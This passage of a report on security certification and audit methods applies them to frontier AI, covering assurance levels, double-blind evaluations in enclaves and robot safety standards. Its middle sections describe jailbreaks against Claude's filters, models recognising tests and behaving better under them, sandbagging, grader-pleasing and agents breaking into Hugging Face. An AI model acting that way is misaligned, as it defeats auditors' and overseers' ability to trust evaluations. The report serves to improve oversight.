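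| EAL4 | Detailed design; source code | Use the code to look for weaknesses | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Partly formal description of the design | Search for weaknesses more methodically | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of the security policy | Search with a highly skilled attacker in mind | High |
| EAL7 | Formal specification and high-level design | Also repeat all the developer's tests | High |

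The last column is based on a points system, in which evaluators score an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. For example, an expert (6 points) with specialised equipment (4 points) might need between two weeks and a month (4 points) to break a product, using only public information and a copy bought in a shop (no points for either). The total is 14, which counts as moderate. At EAL4 the product has to withstand only attacks that score 13 or less, so it could pass with this weakness, but it would fail at EAL5.

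The vendor's description of the operating environment matters just as much. Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against a profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and dealt only with careless or casual attempts to break in. The next year, the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 machines across the internet. The certificate was accurate within its scope, which did not include attacks by hostile outsiders.

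A customer can notice such limits only by reading the report. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, 2012) describes a card terminal, the Ingenico i3300, that was sold as Common Criteria evaluated. A thief could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paper clip onto a line that carried unencrypted PINs. When Murdoch and his collaborators investigated, they could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal and were refused the certification report, although both should have been public. They later found fault with how the evaluation was done.

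### From levels to profiles

In the late 1990s, people who looked for security flaws professionally began to show that evaluated products held up no better under attack than unevaluated ones. By 2005, some of the national bodies behind the Common Criteria doubted that the evaluation process worked. According to Lipner, they eventually concluded that the detailed product examinations brought no benefit.

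Assurance levels also did a poor job of helping buyers compare products. Two firewalls certified at EAL4 might have been evaluated against different security claims, because each vendor wrote its own security target. Evaluation could also take so long that the vendor had moved on to a new version before the certificate was issued. From about 2009, the United States therefore stopped offering evaluations by level and began to require compliance with a protection profile for the type of product.

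A protection profile sets out the threats, requirements and tests for one type of product, such as gateways that connect remote staff to an office network. In one test, the evaluator might present an expired security certificate and check that the gateway refuses the connection. Because the tests are fixed, a second laboratory should get the same result, and a buyer can compare two products that passed. The Common Criteria countries used to recognize one another's certificates automatically up to EAL4, but in 2014 they limited this to shared profiles and the two lowest assurance levels.

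The drawback of this consistency is that a profile mostly tests for mistakes its authors already know about. An evaluator who follows it may never read the source code and has little time to pursue suspicions it doesn't mention. Profiles also go out of date. Schneier on Security objected in 2001 that a standard can't be both general and specific, and that an excellent guide to securing one version of Linux would probably be obsolete within weeks.

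A general-purpose model has too many possible uses to fit a profile, but some parts of an AI company are more conventional. A committee could write a profile for the servers that store model weights, or for the controls on which employees can copy them, borrowing much of it from existing profiles. An auditor could then spend expensive expert time on the model.

### When a patch outdates the certificate

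Cryptographic software is updated faster than it can be certified. The US standards agency NIST runs a programme to validate cryptographic modules, the parts of products that do the encryption, under a standard called FIPS 140. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules. An accredited laboratory tests each module at one of four levels, from ordinary software at level 1 to hardware that resists physical attack at level 4. NIST then reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate for an exact version in named operating environments.

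Suppose a hospital agency runs version 3.1 of a module and a researcher discovers that it sometimes leaks part of a key. The vendor fixes the flaw in a day and releases version 3.1.1, but the certificate covers only 3.1. Because the fix affects security, the laboratory has to retest at least the part that changed, and NIST has to review it again. Until then, the agency must either keep running the certified version with a known flaw or switch to the repaired version before it is certified.

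NIST has a shorter procedure for fixing publicly known vulnerabilities, but in the early 2020s vendors often waited more than a year for NIST to review a new module after the laboratory had finished. A vendor that releases monthly updates could be a dozen versions ahead by then.

A certificate can also lapse without any change to the code, because the standard has been replaced. NIST replaced the standard's second edition, FIPS 140-2, with a third in 2019, and scheduled the remaining certificates under the old edition to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Agencies may keep a module from that list in an existing system if they accept the risk, but they should not choose it for a new one.

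*Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook, suggests that most people would now find it quaint to trust a device because its maker had paid a laboratory $100,000 to test it five years earlier. AI developers change their systems at least as often as other software companies do. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit report list the assumptions behind each finding, such as which filters were active, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This would avoid a certificate that looks valid when it isn't, but it would not shorten the wait for a new one.

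### Breaking in on purpose

In a penetration test, an organization has testers attack its own systems. The client and the testers agree on which systems are in scope, how long the test will last and what the testers may not do, such as disrupting a hospital's network. The testers then look for a way in, often by combining small weaknesses, and report how they got in.

A break-in is strong evidence, because the client can watch it happen again. A failure to break in is much weaker. Suppose the client thinks there is an even chance that its system has a serious hole, and testers of this quality would find such a hole four times out of ten. If they find nothing, the client's estimate should fall only from 50% to

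(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

If an intelligence agency could find a hole but these testers would find it only once in 20 attempts, their failure to find it lowers the estimated probability that it exists only from 50% to 48.7%. The client has learned something about the system's security against attackers like the testers, but next to nothing about its security against better ones.

Bug bounties widen the search by paying anyone who reports a flaw. In 2016, about 1,400 people registered for Hack the Pentagon, the Defense Department's first bounty programme, and found 138 valid vulnerabilities in a few weeks. Many people with different habits will notice flaws that a small team misses. But the sponsor can't tell how hard anyone tried, and the most skilled participants can sometimes earn more elsewhere. In 2016 Apple offered at most $200,000 for a flaw, while a broker that resold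 flaws to governments advertised $1.5 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely.

AI companies use both methods, usually calling them red-teaming. Anthropic reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a system of filters for its Claude model, and that none found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that got past the filters on all ten test questions. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a revised version for a week. Four people got through all eight stages of that challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The systems were not identical, because the earlier one had refused too many harmless requests to be practical, but the second result is still a reason not to treat a result like the first as proof of safety.

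A test that finds no vulnerabilities is more informative if the auditor gives the testers better access. A tester who can read the source code, or switch off a model's filters to test the model without them, needs less time and luck than an outside attacker. If such a tester still fails, that is some evidence that attackers with less access would fail too. The audit report should describe the testers' skill, time and access along with the result, much as the Common Criteria's points system does.

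### Four levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to state how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. Each level adds access to the one below it:

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, including its written reasoning, with filters on or off; an organisation chart; limited internal information | Most of what the company says about itself | The tests found no glaring problem, for example no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Yes; pilots had taken place |
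| AAL-2: months | Some of a model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; full safety documents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its own tests as described and followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3: several years | All models, weights and training data; internal messages about safety; any decision or process | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no secret training run above an agreed size | Perhaps early 2027 |
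| AAL-4: continuous | Also tamper-evident records from the hardware, and facilities at short notice | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has a completely new way to cheat | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to evade them | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year.

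Much of the extra access is meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. An auditor may examine the flagship model while engineers use a less restricted version internally. The company may loosen a filter after the test. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, such as a cautious model and a program that splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. The public interface may be well defended while the servers that hold the weights are not, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards.

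By late 2026 AAL-1 was clearly feasible and parts of AAL-2 were in use. OpenAI's embedded assessments gave outsiders some of the technical access that AAL-2 requires, but did not reach that level because they included too little contact with employees and too little coverage of governance. No known audit has come close to AAL-3, which gives the auditor authority to examine anything.

Like the Common Criteria levels, the AALs grade the evidence rather than the product. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Buyers often read EAL4 as a measure of quality, and they could easily misread AAL-2 in the same way.

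A bigger difference between the two scales is whom the evaluator distrusts. Common Criteria evaluators look mainly for flaws that an outside attacker could use, and they rely on documents from the vendor. The AALs are ranked by how much deception by the company itself the auditor could detect. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements, while an AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company is wealthy and determined to cheat. The Common Criteria also specify what an evaluator must do at each level, while the AALs are still broad enough that two auditors could apply them quite differently. Experience with the Orange Book's term "named objects" suggests that arguments over how to interpret the AALs will start once real companies ask for a grade.

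Secrecy is a larger obstacle to the higher assurance levels than cost, because a company would have to show outsiders almost everything it wants to keep secret. The Orange Book's top classes failed partly because their labels made a computer more expensive and less pleasant to use. An AAL-3 audit does not change the product, and its cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue even for a company at the Illinois threshold.

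Other industries have partly solved the problem of sharing sensitive information with outsiders. When one company considers buying another, the most sensitive files may go into a "clean room" that only a "clean team" can access. Members of that team take no part in decisions where the information could cause a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for AI audits, along with monitored laptops, work on the company's premises, and auditors who each see only one part of the operation. They also want to stop the company from watching the tests, so that it can't train its models to pass them.

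### Testing Gemini without showing the questions

Under ordinary access arrangements, either the evaluator exposes its test questions or the developer exposes its model weights. If the evaluator sends questions through the developer's interface, the developer receives them and could train on them, by accident or on purpose. A later model might then refuse the exact requests for bomb-making instructions used in the test but answer a slightly different one. If the developer sends its weights to the evaluator instead, it risks losing its most valuable asset. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights so that it could keep a test secret.

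In August 2026 Google and AVERI, an auditing institute led by Brundage, reported a way to avoid this problem. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the consortium MLCommons keeps partly private. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The AI Safety Institute in Singapore ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined, which wrote the software that coordinated the two sides, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the questions or the answers and the evaluators could not see the weights.

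The model and the questions met in a secure enclave, which is a protected area of a computer whose owner can't read what is inside. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. The chip also provides attestation, or proof of which software is running. The intended procedure has five steps:

1. One party rents the machine. It gets the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
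2. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its fingerprint, a number that changes if anybody alters the software. The chip signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key from the factory, and the chip's maker vouches for that key.
3. Each party builds the same software from public source code, or asks somebody it trusts to do so, and compares the fingerprints. If one doesn't match, the party sends nothing.
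4. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends the questions and any code for marking the answers, all in encrypted form.
5. Both parties approve the calculation. The enclave runs it and releases only the output they agreed on.

The fourth step is difficult because each party's code may also contain trade secrets. An evaluator who can't read the developer's code has no obvious way of knowing that it won't copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues point out that even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which are not themselves secret. They would let a party hide part of its code if an automatic check confirms that the hidden part uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere.

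Trask and colleagues disclose that the pilot fell short of this design in three ways. First, the engineers found it too much work to run Gemini using only open-source components, so some of Google's code was neither inspected nor on the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Second, outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprints, because each build uses private signing keys. Its source code is open, however, and an outside party had validated the build process. Third, Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

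The shortfalls matter more because Google, the company under test, was also the cloud provider. An enclave is supposed to protect its users as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker don't conspire against them, so the evidence against a deliberate leak by Google depended partly on trusting Google. The encryption probably did make an accidental leak of the questions much less likely, which is useful because accidental leaks are common. Trask and colleagues cite research by Xu and others that, on their reading, found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in about half of 31 models.

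Because AVERI could not see the weights in the enclave, it also could not confirm by inspection that they were the ones customers use. It would have needed another check, such as comparing the statistical pattern of the model's answers with that of the public version. The AAL-2 description includes a check of this kind.

AVERI marked the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research, and the partners published no safety score. They showed that the method can work, at least on a model small enough for a single processor. Their test goes well beyond a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and five questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues had also built an earlier prototype, described in *Attestable Audits*. The largest models need many processors working together, which the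 partners have yet to try. The encryption should slow the calculation by less than 5%, although that figure comes from the chipmaker's earlier measurements. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare double-blind evaluation to keeping an exam paper hidden until the day of the exam. Hiding the paper prevents a student from memorising the answers, but not from behaving well only while the examiner is present.

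### Volkswagen's two kinds of driving

US regulators measured car exhaust in a laboratory, with the car's wheels on rollers and a driver following a published pattern of speeds, so carmakers could program a car to recognise the test. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars monitored the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

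Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, paid them to fit three diesel cars with portable instruments and drive them on ordinary roads. One car covered about 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in California's state laboratory.

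The gap did not prove fraud, because cars often pollute more on the road than in a laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that barely helped. Californian officials kept testing, and the regulators threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed "defeat device" software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

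Within days, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions they could not predict. The EU had started work on a road test before the scandal and made it compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. At first, these cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test. The EU kept the laboratory test because its results are easier to compare.

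Researchers could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust without relying on anything the car reported, and they didn't need the company's permission to drive it. Both helped expose the company's emissions cheating. A stricter check on whether the tested car matched the ones on sale would not have caught it, because the cars and their software were the same. An honest laboratory or a longer test on the same rollers would not have helped either.

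### When the model recognises the test

Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested. A model that notices a test might still behave as it would anywhere else, but the auditor can't assume so. Unlike the cars in the Volkswagen emissions case, a model can behave differently during a test without anyone at the company intending it, so the auditor can't rule this out by establishing that the staff are honest.

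Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Three million clean trials would normally support a claim that it misbehaves less than once in a million times. But if the model recognised 99% of those trials as tests, only the other 30,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and they support a claim of less than once in 10,000 times. If it recognised all of them, the auditor has learned nothing about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and running more trials of the same kind would not help. The auditor usually doesn't know what percentage of the trials the model recognised.

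A model that shows no dangerous abilities in a test may be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that prompting alone did not reliably bring out abilities that models were withholding, but further training on the task did. A model's tendencies are harder to test, because training it to behave differently changes the tendencies the auditor wants to measure.

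Auditors can respond by making the test look more like ordinary work, for example by reusing real requests with the personal details removed. This is worth doing, but they will have to keep making tests more realistic as models improve. They can also examine the system's internals, as researchers later did when they found Volkswagen's test-recognition logic in its engine software. In a neural network, auditors can look for internal signals that go with recognising a test, suppress them and see whether the behaviour changes. Such methods need at least partial access to the model's internals, which AAL-1 does not provide.

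Apollo Research also wants to examine the model's history. According to MINT Research's summary, Apollo thinks a tendency to scheme may peak partway through training and then disappear from view before the final version, the one everybody tests. Apollo therefore proposes that outsiders test intermediate versions, read the training data and the model's attempts at training tasks, and review what the developer did about each warning sign. A developer that repeatedly removes objectionable reasoning from the training examples could teach the model to hide it, even if each correction seemed sensible. Apollo intends to sell this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it also has some evidence. In one scenario, an early version of an OpenAI model chose what would please the grader over what the developers wanted 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time, a change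 that testing only the later version would have missed.

Developers have only begun to allow this kind of access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' discussions from about 1,300 transcripts. Their agreed scope excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The embedded assessments that followed do cover training.

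The closest equivalent to the portable exhaust meter is a record of what a model does for real users, which auditors could sample without running a test that the model could recognise. Privacy limits what they can read, and someone still has to judge which answers are good, whereas an exhaust meter's reading needs no such judgement. The Passat polluted on every ordinary journey, so one long drive exposed it, but a model might behave well for months because no user had given it access to anything worth stealing.

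## Robots: certifying the machine, the installation and the operating conditions

A robot maker can't promise that its arm will be safe in every factory, because safety depends on what the buyer attaches to the arm and where they put it. An arm that stacks cardboard boxes behind a fence may be harmless, while an identical arm holding a cutting tool beside a walkway could kill somebody. Robot safety rules therefore divide responsibility between the maker of the arm, the firm that installs it and the employer that uses it. Rules for automated vehicles also limit where and when the vehicles may operate. Developers of general-purpose AI models face the robot maker's problem in a more extreme form, because they know even less about what their customers will do.

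### Two deaths and a growing standard

In January 1979 a robot at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, struck and killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. His family won $10 million, then the largest personal injury award in the state's history, later raised to $15 million, according to IFLScience's *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago*. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, went to repair a robotic arm. Unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) reports that Urada bypassed the fence for unknown reasons, and the arm killed him.

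Like Urada's accident, many robot accidents happen during installation, programming, testing or repair rather than normal production, according to studies in Sweden and Japan that OSHA cites in its technical manual for inspectors. The manual describes one accident that required no component failure. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then sent the signal to continue, and the robot resumed its programmed path and hit the worker.

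Japan issued rules in 1983, an American standard followed in 1986, and the first edition of ISO 10218, the international standard, came out in 1992. A3's *New Robot Safety Standard Approved* (2013) reports that the American standard changed little between 1999 and 2012, when a revision aligned it with the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. The next edition of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years and came out in February 2025, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). It adds cybersecurity requirements and clarifies those for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system acting correctly.

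The part of ISO 10218 on the arm grew from 50 pages to 95, and the part on installation grew from 72 to 223, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. The installation part grew more, mainly because it absorbed most of a separate document on robots that share a space with people. The matching American standard now has 374 pages. It is not an OSHA regulation, so an American employer mostly makes it binding through a contract with whoever installs the robot.

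### Who answers for what

The firm that installs a robot is called an integrator. It combines the arm with a gripper or other tool, conveyors, sensors and fences into a robot application or cell. Some robot makers and employers do this work themselves.

| Party | What it answers for | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The arm, its controls and its built-in safety functions | Test results and instructions for safe use |
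| Integrator | The whole cell, including the tool, the workpiece and the layout | A risk assessment for each application, and tests on site |
| Employer | Safe use and upkeep | Acceptance checks, training records and periodic tests |

ISO (2025) classes a robot arm alone as "partly completed machinery". The standard also no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" for a robot that works beside people, because only a finished application can be validated as safe for such work. Salespeople may still use the term, but a buyer can't infer from it whether the gripper has sharp edges.

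For the same reason, OSHA's manual recommends separate risk assessments for robots that look identical and stand in the same plant. They may handle different parts and follow different paths, or one may stand beside a wall that could trap somebody. In one accident, a robot pinned a worker against a post. The worker would have been in danger even if the arm had met every requirement for robot arms.

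The employer also needs to check the integrator's work. OSHA advises employers to write the standard into the contract, check compliance when they accept the cell, and test it again periodically. One quick check is to compare the robot's checksum, a short number calculated from its safety settings, with the one from the last inspection. If they differ, somebody has changed a setting, perhaps by raising a speed limit to meet a production target.

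Companies that build products on AI models could use checksums for their own filters, instructions and permissions. They usually can't calculate one for the model itself, because it runs on the developer's servers. The developer can also change the model when these companies have changed nothing in their own products.

### How far away is far enough?

Where people should stay clear of a moving robot, the integrator can install a light grid, a set of beams that triggers a stop when anybody breaks one. The grid has to stand far enough away for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. The traditional formula is

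S = K × T + C,

where S is the minimum distance, K is a person's approach speed, T is the time from the broken beam to a complete stop, and C allows for how far the person could already have reached through the beams.

An equipment manual, ManualsLib's *Calculation formula for safety distance S in accordance with EN 999*, works through the case of a robot that takes 250 milliseconds to stop. The light grid takes another 5 milliseconds to react. With a walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second and 850 millimetres for the length of an arm,

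S = 1,600 × 0.255 + 850 = 1,258 mm.

Suppose the brakes then wear until the robot takes 400 milliseconds to stop. The required distance becomes 1,600 × 0.405 + 850 = 1,498 mm, so the grid is 24 centimetres too close. Employers therefore need to keep measuring the stopping time after the integrator has left.

The formula also assumes that people walk. Somebody running at 3,000 millimetres per second would cover 765 millimetres before the robot in the original example stopped, and end up 493 millimetres from the danger point, which is within arm's reach. An auditor can see this assumption and object to it if workers in that part of the factory are likely to run.

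The 2024 edition of the underlying standard, ISO 13855, changes the formula to S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a safety equipment maker, explains that DDS allows for reach, as C did, while Z covers factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. If the integrator measures the stopping time, the calculation uses the slowest of ten stops.

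The new edition also has a calculation for machines that move towards people. Suppose a mobile robot travels at 1,000 millimetres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly, stopping in 0.4 seconds. It covers 100 millimetres while reacting and 200 while braking. A person walking towards it covers 800 millimetres in the same half-second, so the robot must detect the person from at least 1,100 millimetres plus the allowances for reach and error.

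### How hard a robot may push

Keeping people at a distance doesn't work if a worker and a robot have to assemble the same part. OSHA's manual describes three main ways for them to share a space. The robot can slow down as a worker approaches and stop before contact. The worker can guide the robot by hand while holding down a control. Or the robot can touch the worker, as long as the force and pressure are too low to cause injury.

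ISO published limits for this last arrangement in 2016, in the document that it has now mostly merged into ISO 10218. They differ between parts of the body:

| Body region | Force if the body part is trapped | Force if it can move away | Pressure if it is trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 110 newtons | 220 newtons | 140 newtons per cm² |
| Thigh | 220 newtons | 440 newtons | 250 newtons per cm² |

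A force of 110 newtons is about the weight of 11 kilograms. Contact with the face, temples or throat should not happen at all.

The pressure limits came from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small, flat probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. ISO set the limit for each point at the 75th percentile of the recorded values. About three-quarters of the values were therefore at or below the limit, so a contact that complies with it may hurt. The force limits came from a review of published research.

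The integrator has to check pressure as well as force because pressure depends on the shape of the tool. If a robot presses a thigh with 100 newtons through a flat pad of 4 square centimetres, the pressure is 25 newtons per square centimetre, far below the limit. If it presses with the same force through a corner of 0.25 square centimetres, the pressure is 400 newtons per square centimetre, well above the limit. The arm and its settings are the same in both cases, so the maker can't determine whether the pressure will be within the limit until the tool is chosen. The integrator therefore measures the pressure at each likely contact and compares it with the limit.

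These numbers apply only to the workplaces that ISO 10218 covers, which exclude the public and have only working adults near the robot. A factory robot that complies with the standard may still be unsafe for a child or a frail hospital patient.

### When the safeguard itself learns

These methods work well for a machine with a simple safeguard that is separate from its program. When a worker breaks a light beam, the safety circuit stops the robot no matter what its program was about to do. Even if that program includes a neural network that decides how to grip each part, the auditor does not need to understand the network. The auditor needs to know how quickly the robot stops, how far the beam is from the robot and how often the circuit fails, all of which engineers can measure.

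AI developers can build safeguards like this too. A payment system can block a software agent from spending more than $100, and a test server can have no connection to the internet. An auditor can check either one without predicting the model's behaviour. Unlike a robot arm, though, a capable agent may search for gaps in its barrier and find one, so an auditor also has to attack the barrier as a security tester would.

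The separation disappears if the safeguard relies on machine learning. Suppose a factory replaces its light grid with a camera and a neural network trained to recognise people. The distance formula still works if the network detects the worker, but it can't be used to predict whether the network will detect someone who is crouching or half hidden behind a sheet of metal. Whether the robot is safe then depends on how often the network makes mistakes, which is a harder question to answer.

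From 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require a notified body to assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and any machine with such a safety function built in. The maker won't be able to avoid this assessment by following a harmonised standard, as makers of many other machines can. The rule doesn't cover a robot that learns to grip parts behind an ordinary fence, because the learned behaviour doesn't perform the safety function. It is less clear whether the regulation's term "self-evolving" includes a network that the maker trains once and then freezes.

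Requiring an outside assessor here makes sense, and the idea also applies to frontier AI. Many of the filters that stop language models from giving dangerous answers are themselves trained models. A similar rule would have a third party assess those filters first and leave simpler barriers, such as spending limits, to the company's own staff. But the rule only determines who does the assessment. The notified body will still need a method for assessing a learned safety function, and the aviation drafts show how unsettled such methods are.

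It is also unclear how the AI Act applies to robots. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, notes that working near people does not by itself make a robot's AI high-risk under the Act. Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, which discusses whether the exemption covers surgical robots, reports that it is still uncertain how to classify AI functions in products that combine several technologies.

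An industrial arm bolted to the floor is usually safest when it stops, but a two-legged humanoid robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the emergency stop was meant to protect. In 2025 ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. The standard needs to define a safe state for robots that can't safely be switched off while standing.

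### Two audits of robots in healthcare

In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) tried out an audit on the vision module of GARMI, a care robot still in the research phase. The project team had analyzed the ethics of the design substantially, but had kept too few records of its data and models for the whole system to be audited. The auditors also raised privacy questions because the module collected data on patients' facial expressions, gestures and body positions. The team could still fix these problems in the next round of development.

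Two of the same researchers have since studied robots that clean hospital ventilation systems. In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) turned the Act's duties, such as risk management and human oversight, into criteria that auditors could check. The robots use reinforcement learning, and much of the evidence about their behaviour comes from simulation, where mistakes do no physical damage. But a simulator may leave out the dust, dents or bends in a real duct. The researchers concluded that existing audit methods, mostly designed for software and supervised learning, are not enough for such robots, because success in simulation doesn't guarantee safety in a hospital.

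Lucaj and colleagues also found that responsibility was spread across several parties, which had no harmonised standards to follow. The audit helped most when it started early. That finding comes from one type of robot, but it is consistent with the GARMI project's experience and with the aviation authorities' practice of reviewing plans before developers write the code.

An earlier paper, *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (2021), proposes that auditors write down what the robot must do, then vary its surroundings and tasks in a controlled way to see when it stops complying. People would judge which behaviour counts as safe, because they are bad at expressing their preferences as a formula in advance. The test would roughly identify the conditions in which the robot can be trusted, and regulators of automated vehicles ask for something very similar.

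### Where a car may drive itself

An automated car has no fence and no fixed workplace, so its maker specifies an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to work, usually including types of road, speeds and weather. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, originally allowed a car to drive itself only at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car must detect when it is about to leave these conditions and signal the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it must stop by itself.

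The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles and the UN's assessment method for automated driving combine several kinds of evidence:

- *An audit of the maker's safety management system*, to see whether the company looks for hazards systematically and acts on what it finds.
- *Track tests*, which can repeat a dangerous event exactly, such as a dummy stepping out from behind a parked van.
- *Road tests*, which expose the car to traffic that nobody has arranged.
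- *In-service reporting*, which picks up events too rare to occur in any test.

Makers can also use simulation to cover many more situations, if they show that it matches reality. The UN forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on a worldwide regulation based on this method.

Regulators need the combination because no practical amount of test driving would be enough. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, a tester would need about 250 million miles without a death. A road test for approval covers a tiny fraction of that, so it can reveal clumsy driving but can't establish a death rate. The management audit provides weaker evidence about any particular car, but it helps regulators judge whether the maker will notice and correct problems the tests missed.

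The operational design domain (ODD) makes testing manageable by limiting the conditions it must cover. A car approved to drive itself only on motorways doesn't need testing at a school crossing, provided its self-driving system won't operate there.

### Certifying a model that has no fixed use

The main objection to borrowing from robotics is that a general-purpose AI model has no fixed use or setting to certify. The same model may write a school essay, summarise a patient's records and plan the movements of a warehouse robot. Nobody can assess all these uses the way an integrator assesses a single robot cell.

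In 2023, when the US government asked for views on AI accountability, Heidy Khlaaf was head of machine-learning assurance at the security firm Trail of Bits. She had previously led safety audits of critical software. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, she argued that assessing the risks of generative models had become intractable because nobody had defined the conditions in which they were supposed to work. She proposed defining those conditions through operational design domains (ODDs), modelled on the ones used for vehicles.

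Khlaaf argued that an audit should test a claim for which somebody can be held to account, and a score on a general benchmark may have nothing to do with that claim. A claim such as "this system is safe" can be true only within certain limits. The developer therefore has to state the intended use first, so that an auditor can look for hazards and regulators can help decide how much risk is tolerable. If regulators don't, companies that want to sell the system will in effect decide it. Khlaaf wanted most rules to come from the sector in which people use the AI, with lighter treatment for harmless applications. She opposed a general licence for AI, which she thought would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

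If a hospital chatbot's stated job is to help adult patients book appointments, in English and without access to prescriptions, an auditor can ask specific questions, such as what happens if a patient describes chest pain or the booking system is down. Without the stated job, the auditor would have to consider everything that anyone might ask a chatbot.

Keeping the system inside its domain is the difficult part. A car can measure its speed and find its position on a map, but the chatbot has to judge from a patient's words whether a question about an appointment has turned into a question about an overdose, and that judgement is itself learned. Limits on access are easier to enforce. A chatbot with no connection to the prescription system can't change a prescription, however a patient words the request. ODDs should therefore transfer better to AI where the developer can define them by what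 the system can access and who can use it than where they depend on the subject of a conversation.

Some risks of frontier AI also arise before anyone has chosen a use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, not to a customer whose product an auditor could have certified. A model that can help design a weapon is dangerous if a thief copies its weights, whatever its developer intended it for. Khlaaf partly allows for this by accepting that developers have to evaluate a language model's capabilities before they can do a proper risk assessment, because nobody yet fully understands what such models can do or how they fail. But she wants those evaluations tied to applications, which does little to address capabilities that nobody intended to sell.

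OSHA expects an employer that installs its own robots to meet an integrator's requirements. By the same reasoning, an AI company that runs an unreleased model on its own servers has an installation that an auditor could assess. Before the first run, the auditor could check which networks the model can reach, which passwords it holds, and who can shut it down. This would cover much of the model's internal use, but not use by people who steal the model or download one with public weights, because they choose the operating conditions themselves.

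### Audits of the combined system

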